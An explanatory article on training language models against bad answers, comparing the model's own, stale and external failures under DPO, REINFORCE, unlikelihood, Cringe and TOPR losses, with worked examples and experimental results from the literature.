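# Training a language model on its own failures or on failures from elsewhere

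## Failures as a training signal

A large language model first learns to continue text from a very large corpus. Further training, called post-training, then teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of post-training uses bad answers as well as good ones. Some methods make a bad answer less likely, and others train the model to criticise or correct it. The bad answers can come from the model being trained, from other models or from people, and researchers disagree about which source improves the model most.

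Suppose a model is asked for the original price of a jacket that costs 80 dollars after a 20 percent discount. A good answer divides 80 by 0.8 and gets 100 dollars. The developer also has three wrong answers. The model itself, over repeated attempts, sometimes adds 20 percent of 80 and gets 96 dollars. A teacher, on request, writes a wrong solution that takes the discount off a second time and gets 64 dollars. A much smaller model repeats the question and then answers "20".

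One reason to train against the 96 dollars is that users will see the model make that mistake, whereas lowering the probability of an answer the model would never have given may change very little. There are also good reasons to use the other two answers. The teacher may know of an important mistake that doesn't happen to appear in the model's samples, and the smaller model's muddled answer may differ from the good answer so clearly that the contrast is easier to learn from. What training does with a bad answer helps explain why experiments disagree.

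### Raising and lowering an answer's probability

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

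Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_1$ to $y_T$ for the answer's tokens in order. Researchers call such a distribution over answers a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If an answer has fifty tokens, each with a probability of 90 percent, the whole answer has a probability of about half a percent. Training therefore works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

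Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only answers worth imitating. Each step adjusts the parameters to raise $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the given answer. Training against a failure adjusts them to lower this value for the failed answer. If the probability of the 96-dollar answer falls from 0.3 to 0.03, its natural logarithm drops by about 2.3.

Lowering an answer's probability differs from raising it in more than sign, because only raising specifies which answer should gain. The probabilities of all answers must sum to 1, so whatever the 96 dollars loses has to go to other answers, perhaps to 100 dollars and perhaps to 64. Where it goes depends in part on how likely the lowered answer was to begin with.

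### The rejected half of a preference pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, settles part of this by pairing each failure with a better answer. Each training example consists of a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The method also needs a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage, usually straight after SFT. Write $\Delta(y)$ for how far training has moved the logarithm of an answer's probability from its starting point:

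$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss, which training tries to make small, is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \Delta(y_w) - \beta\, \Delta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the policy stays to the reference model. The loss falls when the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. This can happen even when both lose probability, if the rejected answer loses more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this as a frequent outcome.

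The gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, separates the two halves of the update:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[w \,\big(\underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}_{\text{raises the chosen answer}} \; - \; \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}_{\text{lowers the rejected answer}}\big)\Big]$$

$$w = \sigma\big(\beta\, \Delta(y_l) - \beta\, \Delta(y_w)\big)$$

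Training moves the model's parameters against the gradient, so the term with $y_l$ pushes down the probability of the failure. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) call this kind of push a negative gradient in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*.

The weight $w$ matters for any comparison of sources. At the first step the policy equals the reference model, so $w$ is one half for every pair. It shrinks as the policy learns to separate the two answers, and is about 0.12 once the difference inside the brackets reaches −2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate. Since $w$ multiplies both halves, changing the rejected answer also changes how strongly the step raises the chosen one. If the policy can easily separate a failure from the chosen answer, the pair soon has little effect on training.

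The formula is the same whoever produced $y_l$. In the original recipe, the reference model generates both answers and people pick the better one, but Rafailov and colleagues also allowed for public collections of pairs. If the model that generated a collection is unavailable, they advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the collection's chosen answers, to reduce the distribution shift between the two.

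### Failures with a negative reward

Reinforcement learning needs no pairs. The model generates an answer, a grader scores it, and the score decides the direction of the update. In REINFORCE, the simplest such method, the policy-gradient update for a sampled answer is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, A(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $A$, the advantage, is the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward. If the model tries the jacket question four times and succeeds once, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so the update lowers the wrong ones.

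An attempt with a reward of zero thus gets a negative advantage only because another attempt did better. When all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the failures have no effect. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* for GRPO, a common method that uses the group's average reward as its baseline. PPO, an older method that takes several steps on the same samples, also limits the effect of failures. Lambert explains that it stops lowering a token's probability once that probability has fallen by a set fraction since sampling.

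In these methods the failures come from the model itself, or from a version a few steps old. Fresh sampling and the negative gradient are separate properties, and Tajwar and colleagues classify methods by both. DPO on a fixed collection lowers the probability of bad answers without sampling new ones. Other methods sample from the current model and fine-tune only on the best answers, so they use fresh samples but no negative gradient. A gain from training on the model's own output may therefore not come from its failures.

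### Own, stale and external failures

A model's own failures are bad answers sampled from the model being trained, at or near its current state. Stale failures come from an earlier version of that model. External failures are bad answers written by people or other models, or made by corrupting good answers.

Training data is better described on a scale from on-policy to off-policy than by the usual two categories. Zhao and colleagues count fresh samples from the current policy as on-policy and everything else as off-policy, which groups the model's own output from earlier in the same run with mistakes that a teacher wrote. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied the number of training steps, $s$, between updates of the copy that generated the answers. The answers always came from the latest model at $s = 1$ and from the starting model at $s = \infty$.

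On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests with those of a fixed competitor, the starting model won 27.3 percent of comparisons. Training on answers from the starting model raised this to 53.2 percent. Refreshing the answers every ten steps raised it to 81.6 percent, and refreshing them at every step raised it to 83.1 percent. On the Math500 problems, the run without refreshing reached 53.7 percent correct, and the best result, 58.9 percent, came from refreshing only every hundred steps. Slightly stale answers did little or no harm, while never refreshing them lowered scores considerably. The chosen answers grew stale along with the rejected ones, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of stale failures.

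Even $s = 1$ falls slightly short of the end of the scale. Lambert notes that the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters, and that large systems keep generating answers while the model trains.

Papers use "on-policy" and "off-policy" inconsistently, so the labels are a poor guide to where an experiment's training data came from. Very often "on-policy" means "sampled once from the starting model", as in *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025). *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) applies the term to answers from the current model or a recent checkpoint. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents the training of an open family of models, requires only one answer in each pair to come from the starting model; the other comes from a different model. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the opposite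 label, "off-policy", for answers the model generated before training.

A failure's origin also matters less in itself than as a sign of how far the failure is from what the model would generate. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats the source of the answers as the choice that determines how the data relates to the policy, since the policy is often unlikely to generate outside answers. But origin is not always a reliable sign, because the teacher could just as well have written 96 dollars, and a stale failure may be one the model no longer makes.

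### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An experiment on the source of failures should change only the source. The starting model, the training method and five other things need to stay the same.

1. The chosen answers. Every DPO step raises one answer while it lowers another, so if both change, a gain may come from better answers to imitate. On a set of competition mathematics problems, *3D-Properties* (2024) compared pairs sampled entirely from the model with pairs that joined the data set's written solutions to another model's wrong ones, though it also tested mixed pairings.

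2. The grader, meaning the person, program or model that decides which answer is better. In *Tulu 3*, five judge models labelled the same 10,000 prompts and their answers, and the average benchmark score after training ranged from 56.6 to 57.3. That is a small spread, but differences between sources can be small too. Li and Khashabi found gaps of less than half a point, on a different set of benchmarks, between training on the model's own pairs and on collected ones.

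3. How bad the failures are. The external wrong answers in *3D-Properties* came from Qwen1.5-7B, an older and weaker model, so their quality changed together with their source. Severity can vary within one source as well. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* drew six answers per prompt from the starting model and paired either the best with the worst or two at random. In several cases DPO did better on the random pairs.

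4. The prompts. *Tulu 3* reports slightly better results with prompts that the model had not met during SFT, and no average gain from growing a data set from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs without adding prompts. A change of source can also change the prompts unnoticed. To build pairs from the model's own mathematics answers, Lanchantin and colleagues needed one right and one wrong attempt, so they skipped problems that the model always or never solved, which in one setting removed roughly half. A fixed collection of wrong solutions can include those problems.

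5. The amount of data and compute. Li and Khashabi gave each method the same number of pairs, but generating the model's own answers took extra computation. With an equal budget, the external side could have trained for longer or on more pairs.

Most published comparisons change several of these at once, and some also change the training method. Li and Khashabi criticize earlier work on on-policy data for this, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found no systematic comparison of preference datasets that kept the training method fixed.

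Even a better-controlled comparison can leave the cause unclear. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs from the smaller aya-3B and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The gains never exceeded 1.7 points, whereas training on the model's own pairs had improved results in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to the origin of the data and rules out its quality. The experiment does not justify that conclusion, because the chosen answers changed along with the rejected ones, and the smaller model may have written worse chosen answers.

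Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, kept the prompts and the grader constant and found that the better source of answer pairs depended on the starting model. A first round of training on pairs of its own answers raised Llama-3's AlpacaEval score by 9.45 points, while pairs from a public collection raised it by 3.14. For Zephyr, another open model, its own pairs added 5.58 points and the collection added 12.65. Here too, both answers in each pair changed with the source, so neither result separates the effect of the failures from that of the chosen answers.

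## Unlikelihood training against repetition

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced unlikelihood training to stop language models from repeating themselves. The method lowers the probability of a bad continuation without pairing it with a better one, so an experimenter can change the failures without changing the text the model learns to imitate. Researchers used it to train models against both their own failures and failures from elsewhere several years before DPO.

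"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" describes a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. The model continued passages using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. Given a sentence about a song with lyrics in several languages, it alternated between Spanish and Italian a few times and then wrote "Portuguese" over and over. On average, 44.2 percent of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6 percent in human text.

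The unlikelihood loss for a bad token $c$ after the text $x_{<t}$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The loss is about 2.3 when the model gives $c$ a probability of 0.9, and about 0.01 when the probability is 0.01. The gradient on the token's score, the number that the model converts into a probability, also shrinks in proportion to the probability. Penalising a token that the model would hardly ever choose therefore changes almost nothing, whereas a loss that lowers $\log p$ directly would keep reducing that token's score. Training combines this penalty with the ordinary likelihood loss, which raises the probability of human text.

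### Negatives from human text and from the model

The token-level version takes its negative examples from human text, and the model never trains on its own output. At each position in an article, it penalises every word that has appeared earlier in the passage, except the correct next word. If the passage reads "French, Spanish and" and continues with "German", the penalty falls on "French", "Spanish", "and" and the comma. The penalty applies throughout training, for up to 150,000 updates.

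The sequence-level version penalises the model's own failures. The current model continues a 50-word passage for 100 words, and the loss penalises each word that belongs to a phrase the text already contains. Welleck and colleagues used it only in a final fine-tuning round of 1,500 updates, about half with the new loss and half with the loss from earlier training.

The table shows the results on held-out articles. Beam search decodes by tracking several candidate continuations and returning the most probable one. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts human text, so lower is better. The last column shows how often crowdworkers found a continuation more natural than one from the ordinarily trained model.

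| Training | Duplicate four-word sequences, greedy | Duplicate four-word sequences, beam search | Perplexity | Preferred over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 | – |
| Token-level | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 | 57% |
| Sequence-level | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 | 71% |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 | 82% |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – | 85% |

The sequence-level version reduced repetition more and did not worsen perplexity. The human judgements are consistent with this but come from few comparisons. The token-level version's 57 percent comes from 17 wins in 30, which could easily be chance. Crowdworkers never compared the two versions with each other. They chose the combination over the sequence-level version alone by 38 to 27, a difference also too small to show which is better.

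A test on GPT-2, an existing language model, shows that extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. Ordinary fine-tuning on the Wikipedia articles lowered duplicates only from 50.6 to 46.0 percent, while sequence-level fine-tuning lowered them to 4.2 percent. However, perplexity was worse after sequence-level fine-tuning, at 18.49 compared with 15.82 after ordinary fine-tuning.

### How much the source explains

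The two versions differ in much more than the source of their negatives. The token-level version penalises single words, including many that a good writer would use again, while the sequence-level version penalises only words inside repeated phrases. The token-level penalty applies after human text, and the sequence-level penalty applies after the model's own text, which may already be looping. The two are also used at different stages of training. The sequence-level version trains under almost exactly the conditions of the greedy test, with the same passage length, continuation length and decoding method. The experiment shows that the sequence-level version reduces repetition more, but not how much of that advantage comes from using the model's own failures.

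Another experiment by Welleck and colleagues separates the effect of training on the model's own continuations from the effect of the phrase rule. They penalised a random tenth of the words in those continuations, whether or not the words repeated anything. On the validation articles, greedy duplicates fell from 42.9 to 25.3 percent, slightly below the 27.4 percent of the token-level version. With the phrase rule they fell to 13.0 percent. Random penalties thus achieved more than half of the phrase rule's improvement, probably because a random word from a looping continuation is often part of the loop. When nine tenths of the words were penalised, greedy duplicates rose slightly to 43.4 percent, and the continuations used only half as many different words as the ordinary model's.

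The reverse experiment, applying the phrase rule to loops that the model did not write, is missing. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) came close in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They copied a sentence from the training text until it filled the model's input, and trained the model to give each repetition about half the probability of the one before. In the same set-up as Welleck and colleagues, this left 22.0 percent duplicates, against 7.6 percent for the two unlikelihood versions combined. Yet their model had better perplexity, at 24.33 against 25.95, and human judges preferred its greedy continuations in 65 percent of comparisons. The unlikelihood-trained model repeated itself less but often strayed from the passage it was continuing.

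The loss changed along with the source of the failures, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the source either. Xu and colleagues found that each repetition of a sentence makes the next one more probable, even when the sentence consists of random words. This suggests why artificial loops can work, since they put a model in much the same position as a loop it started itself. Unlikelihood training did not stop repetition from reinforcing itself, while training on the artificial loops made each repetition lower the probability of the next.

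### Dialogue and contradictions

Li, Roller and colleagues trained a model against some faults using its own output, and against another using human-labelled data, in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019). A program can detect repetition, so they let the model write replies and penalised the repeated phrases. In long answers to questions, the proportion of duplicate phrases fell from 61.7 to 5.5 percent, and the answers had more words in common with human ones.

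Suppressing one fault could make another worse. In conversations about Wikipedia topics, a penalty on phrases copied from the conversation and its background text cut copying from 44.1 to 22.9 percent, but repetition within replies rose from 1.4 to 3.7 percent.

Contradictions are harder to detect automatically, so Li and colleagues took about 110,000 contradictory sentence pairs from a human-labelled collection. Before unlikelihood training on these pairs, the model rated a neutral sentence above a contradictory one in 18 percent of cases. Afterwards it did so in 78 percent, while perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

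These failures came from outside the model, but it already assigned them high probability, so the penalty had plenty of probability to remove. Their perplexity was 12.5, compared with 36.7 for the neutral sentences, perhaps because a contradiction reuses many words of the sentence it contradicts. However, the test measures how the model ranks sentences from the collection, not how often it contradicts itself in its own replies.

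### A second round on the model's own output

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, used the two sources one after the other. Their loss also gives the lost probability a destination. For each token $c$ of a bad text, it samples an alternative from the model's own five most probable other tokens, and trains the model to score that alternative higher:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cringe}} = \log\big(1 + e^{\,s_c - s_+}\big)$$

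Here $s_c$ is the score of the bad token and $s_+$ is the score of the alternative. The method assumes that the model's other likely tokens are reasonable.

The first round of training uses text that people have labelled as good or bad. The model then answers the training prompts, a classifier trained on the human labels labels these answers, and a second round trains on both the old and new data. Adolphs and colleagues tried this on toxic replies, contradictions and general conversation, and the effect of the second round differed greatly across the three.

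| Task and measure | Unlikelihood | Cringe, one round | Cringe, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to toxic prompts | 86.7% | 94.5% | 99.9% |
| Replies without contradictions | 92.3% | 95.3% | 96.5% |
| Conversation, word overlap with human replies, familiar topics | 16.8 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Conversation, word overlap with human replies, new topics | 18.5 | 18.4 | 17.8 |

The safety result is inflated because the classifier that scored the replies had also labelled the training data for the second round. A test with a different toxicity detector still showed a gain, from 97.5 to 99.9 percent. In general conversation, the second round improved results on familiar topics but worsened them on new ones, which Adolphs and colleagues suggest may be due to overfitting. The model generated its own output from the training prompts, so that output added nothing about topics the prompts did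 not cover.

These gains cannot be credited to the model's own failures alone, because the second round also added the model's good answers and more training, and there was no control run with an equal amount of extra human-labelled text. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, extended the loss to preference pairs. On an instruction-following benchmark, a second round on the model's own answers raised the win rate from 52.0 to 54.7 percent with their loss and from 50.2 to 53.6 percent with DPO. But the first round used 10,000 instructions with human preferences, and the second added answers to 20,000 new instructions, so these gains cannot be credited to the model's failures alone either.

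### Unlikelihood losses in 2025 and 2026

Looping became less severe as models grew and their instruction data improved. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes its return in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes an alternative to unlikelihood training, a preference loss on the model's own loops. The token that starts a loop is the rejected choice, and other tokens that the model ranked as plausible at that point are the chosen ones, much as in the Cringe loss.

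The 2019 loss is still in use, though. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to loops in mathematical reasoning. In the paper's main training method, a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that can see the reference solution. Before training, the model also attempts a separate set of problems. When a span of text appears three times in an attempt, the researchers save the third occurrence as a negative example, together with everything before it. On Qwen3-1.7B, adding unlikelihood training on these spans to the main method cut the share of answers that hit the length limit from 7.55 to 2.92 percent, while accuracy rose only from 22.99 to 23.66 percent.

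He and colleagues also tested whether loops from a later version of the model work better. Their standard recipe takes loops from the starting model, and these become outdated during training. For comparison, they collected loops from a copy that had already completed the main training, then trained the starting model again with those as negatives. In the full method, which includes a further loss on when to stop, accuracy rose from 27.82 to 28.38 percent and the share of answers at the length limit fell from 4.77 to 3.50 percent. The trained copy also supplied more usable loops, so the comparison changed their number as well as their source. When GPT-5 instead removed harmless repetitions from the starting model's loops, the share fell to 3.26 percent with no change in accuracy, so choosing the negatives more carefully reduced overlong answers at least as much as taking them from a later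 model.

Other recent work applies the loss to different errors, again mostly with negatives from the model itself. *Pivot-SD* (2026) trains diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. It penalises only selected tokens in failed answers, because a wrong answer often contains correct algebra. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) combines the sources within one step. After each correct prefix, it checks the model's 32 most probable next tokens and penalises those that break the rules of the output language. Some work still uses external failures where a program can generate them. *NSL-MT* (2025), on translation into languages with little training data, generates three to five rule-based errors for every correct translation and trains the model to assign them low probability.

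The original unlikelihood loss has a weakness when applied to long reasoning. It grows without limit as the probability of a penalised token approaches 1, and in a failed solution many of these high-probability tokens are harmless commas and spaces. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), which takes its negative examples from a copy of the model prompted to reason badly, rejects the original loss for this reason.

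Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, kept the unlikelihood loss but gave it a small weight. They penalised 50,000 wrong solutions that a lightly tuned version of the model had written and to which the original model assigned high probability. They also ran the same training without the wrong solutions, using only a teacher's correct solutions to which the model assigned low probability. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 20.2 percent with conventional fine-tuning and 26.2 percent with the correct solutions alone. Adding the wrong solutions lowered it to 25.6 percent. For the 7-billion-parameter model, adding them lowered accuracy from 38.8 to 37.0 percent.

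## Pushing down unlikely answers

Unlike the unlikelihood loss, DPO and REINFORCE push hard against answers the model would almost never give. They lower the logarithm of an answer's probability, which pushes hardest when the probability is small. This is central to the distribution-shift explanation, the usual account of why a model should learn more from its own failures than from failures from elsewhere.

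When a model trains on fresh samples of its own output, a wrong answer with a probability of 30 percent appears in about three samples out of ten. Once training has cut its probability to 1 percent, it appears in about one sample out of a hundred, so updates rarely push it down further. Training therefore concentrates on the mistakes the model still makes. In a fixed data set, a wrong solution from another source comes up once in every pass, even if the model would never write it. Lowering that solution's probability brings little benefit, and the update can also shift probability among the answers that users do see.

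### Four answers to one question

Suppose the model answers the jacket question with a single token. It gives 96 dollars a probability of 0.60, the correct 100 dollars 0.30, 64 dollars 0.09 and 20 dollars 0.01. The model computes a score $z_i$ for each answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. A step of size one that lowers $\log p_k$ changes the scores as follows:

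$$z_k \leftarrow z_k - (1 - p_k), \qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i + p_i \quad \text{for every other answer } i$$

Every other answer's score rises by that answer's probability, so the most probable answer's score rises most. The table shows the probabilities after one step of different kinds.

| Step | 96 (wrong) | 100 (right) | 64 (wrong) | 20 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
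| Lower 20 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Lower 96 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Raise 100 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Raise 100 and lower 20 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Raise 100 and lower 96 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The training step against the 20-dollar answer lowers its probability by less than one percentage point but raises that of the most likely answer by eight points, taken mostly from the other two answers. Because the most likely answer here is wrong, the step makes the correct answer less likely. The same step would have helped if the correct answer, 100 dollars, had been the most likely. The unlikelihood loss would have changed the most likely answer's probability by only about a tenth of a point.

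The last two rows resemble DPO. When one step raises one answer and lowers another, the side effects on the other scores cancel, so only those two answers' scores change. The correct answer becomes more likely in both cases. It reaches 0.72 when the rejected answer is the model's own mistake, but only 0.54 when the rejected answer is 20 dollars, which is less than the 0.59 it would reach with no rejected answer.

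### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this flow of probability towards the favourite the squeezing effect. They proved for a simple softmax classifier that a training step against one label always lowers that label's probability and raises that of the most probable other label. The effect on the remaining labels depends on the starting distribution. The more the favourite dominates and the less likely the lowered label is, the more the remaining labels tend to lose. When they pushed down a label with a probability of about one in 100,000 in a simulation with 50 labels, the favourite rose sharply and even fairly probable labels fell.

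Ren and Sutherland then looked for the effect in language models, running DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of two public collections. The chosen answers, the rejected answers and paraphrases of both all lost probability. To find out which tokens had gained probability, they took the model's most probable next token at each position of the chosen answer and summed the log probabilities. Over eight passes through the data, the sum rose from −113 to −63. Those tokens need not form a good answer, and they suggest that this is why long DPO runs can produce repetitive text.

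In the table, the side effects of the two halves of a pair cancel because both answers follow the same text. They cancel less well in longer answers, because the chosen and rejected answers soon diverge and the model then predicts each one's next token from different text. Ren and Sutherland leave the interaction of the two halves in this case to future work.

Ren and Sutherland did, however, test making the failures more likely without rewriting them. They fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones before starting DPO. At that point, the model was slightly worse than one trained in the usual way, winning about 47 percent of comparisons. After four passes of DPO on the same pairs, it won 69 percent with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 60 percent with Claude 3 Haiku. Both models saw the same rejected answers during DPO, so this is fairly direct evidence that a failure's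 probability matters. But the extra fine-tuning also added training examples, many of them reasonable answers, and some of the gain may come from imitating those. Ren and Sutherland did not track DPO on the model's own samples in the same way.

### Shared parameters

A real model doesn't have a separate score for each answer. All answers depend on the same parameters, so training against one answer also changes others, and an external failure can teach the model something about mistakes it does make. For example, the teacher's answer of 64 dollars and the model's answer of 96 dollars both come from taking 20 percent of the sale price, 80 dollars, which the teacher then subtracts and the model adds. Training against the teacher's solution might make the model less likely to take 20 percent of the sale price in its own.

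Ren and Sutherland observed this kind of spillover during DPO. Paraphrases of the rejected answers lost probability faster than paraphrases of the chosen ones, although neither appeared in the training data. But the similarity that causes spillover may have little to do with the mistake. In their fine-tuning experiments, answers written by ChatGPT strongly influenced one another regardless of topic. Training against a teacher's wrong solutions could therefore partly suppress the teacher's style.

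Because parameters are shared, training on a pair can also lower the probability of its chosen answer. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log probability of the chosen answers while the DPO loss improves. *3D-Properties* also describes this pattern. To rule out complications from long answers, Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time with single-token answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

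This could not happen in the four-answer example, because there a pair always raises its chosen answer. It can happen in a language model because of how the model computes scores. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and compares it with a similar list for each token. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list. When the two tokens are as similar as "No" and "Never", most of what their lists have in common cancels, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

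For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's own representations. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ as the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when the two sums point the same way. Pairs with high scores contribute most to displacement. In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the drop more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

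This weakens the case for using the model's own failures, because two answers sampled from one model often resemble each other, and the mistake can be too close to the chosen answer. Razin and colleagues' analysis and experiments cover both pairs sampled from the model and fixed collections, so fresh sampling alone does not remove the problem. An external failure may be too improbable to be useful, but it can have the advantage of being distinct from the chosen answer.

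### DPO's weight at the first step

In *P2-DPO*, a paper on models that read images, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a different reason to avoid external data. They argue that pairs far outside the reference model's distribution receive almost no gradient. In their account, if the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability near zero, the ratio $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ becomes enormous, so the weight $w$ in the DPO gradient goes to zero.

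This doesn't hold at the start of training. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so the ratio of their probabilities is 1 for every answer, whether the answer's probability is one half or $10^{-50}$. The weight $w$ is then one half, so the factor in front of the gradient, $\beta w$, starts at $\beta/2$ for every pair, whatever its source. Zhang and colleagues let the reference model's probability go to zero while the policy's stays fixed. That describes a policy that has already learned to give the answer, for which a small weight is appropriate. The rest of the gradient doesn't vanish for unlikely answers either, since the push on a token's score grows as its probability shrinks.

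The source can still affect the weight later, because training separates some pairs faster than others. In the four-answer example, though, the source still makes no difference. The steps that lower 20 dollars and 96 dollars each widen the pair's log-probability gap by 2, so with $\beta = 1$ both weights fall from 0.5 to about 0.12.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the opposite problem. When a model easily separates the chosen and rejected answers, the weight often shrinks too little to restrain the push against the rejected one, which leads to squeezing.

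### Failures that never leave the data set

REINFORCE has no weight that fades as training succeeds. With fresh samples it doesn't need one, because a failure that has become rare seldom comes up. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, show what goes wrong when the samples are fixed. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, training tries to maximise

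$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \mu(y) \log \pi_\theta(y) \;-\; \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \mu(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that generated the data. The first sum can never exceed zero. The second part has no upper limit, because $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. Each time a wrong answer becomes ten times less likely, the total rises by another $2.3\,\mu(y)$, even if the model has long stopped giving that answer. A single failure can therefore drive the parameters to extremes.

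The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each update by the ratio $\pi_\theta(y)/\mu(y)$. If the 96-dollar answer had a probability of 0.3 when the model generated it and has 0.03 now, the push against it shrinks to a tenth. With this correction, training minimises the total probability of the wrong answers, which cannot go below zero. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) applies the ratio to failures only and caps it at 1:

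$$\nabla J = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \mu(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \;-\; \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \mu(y)\, \min\!\Big(\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)},\, 1\Big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

TOPR caps the ratio because the ratio for a long answer is a product of many token ratios, and a single very large ratio could damage the model. It uses no ratio for correct answers and imitates them at full strength, as SFT does. If it did use one, the ratio for a correct answer that the model rarely gives would be close to zero, and the model would take very long to learn that answer.

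Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each training problem, then trained on them in a single pass without generating new ones, so the data became more off-policy with every step. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's solutions lacked a recognisable final answer. PPO soon stopped improving because most of the data fell outside the range in which it makes updates. DPO did better but finished well below TOPR. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, TOPR almost doubled the starting model's accuracy.

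The failures contributed to these gains. Training only on correct solutions was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy on GSM8K. TOPR did best on both GSM8K and MATH when correct solutions had only 10 to 20 percent of the weight. In a GSM8K experiment with several rounds of sampling, Le Roux and colleagues kept one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the data with wrong ones. Accuracy reached 79.6 percent, compared with 75.4 percent when they drew solutions at random.

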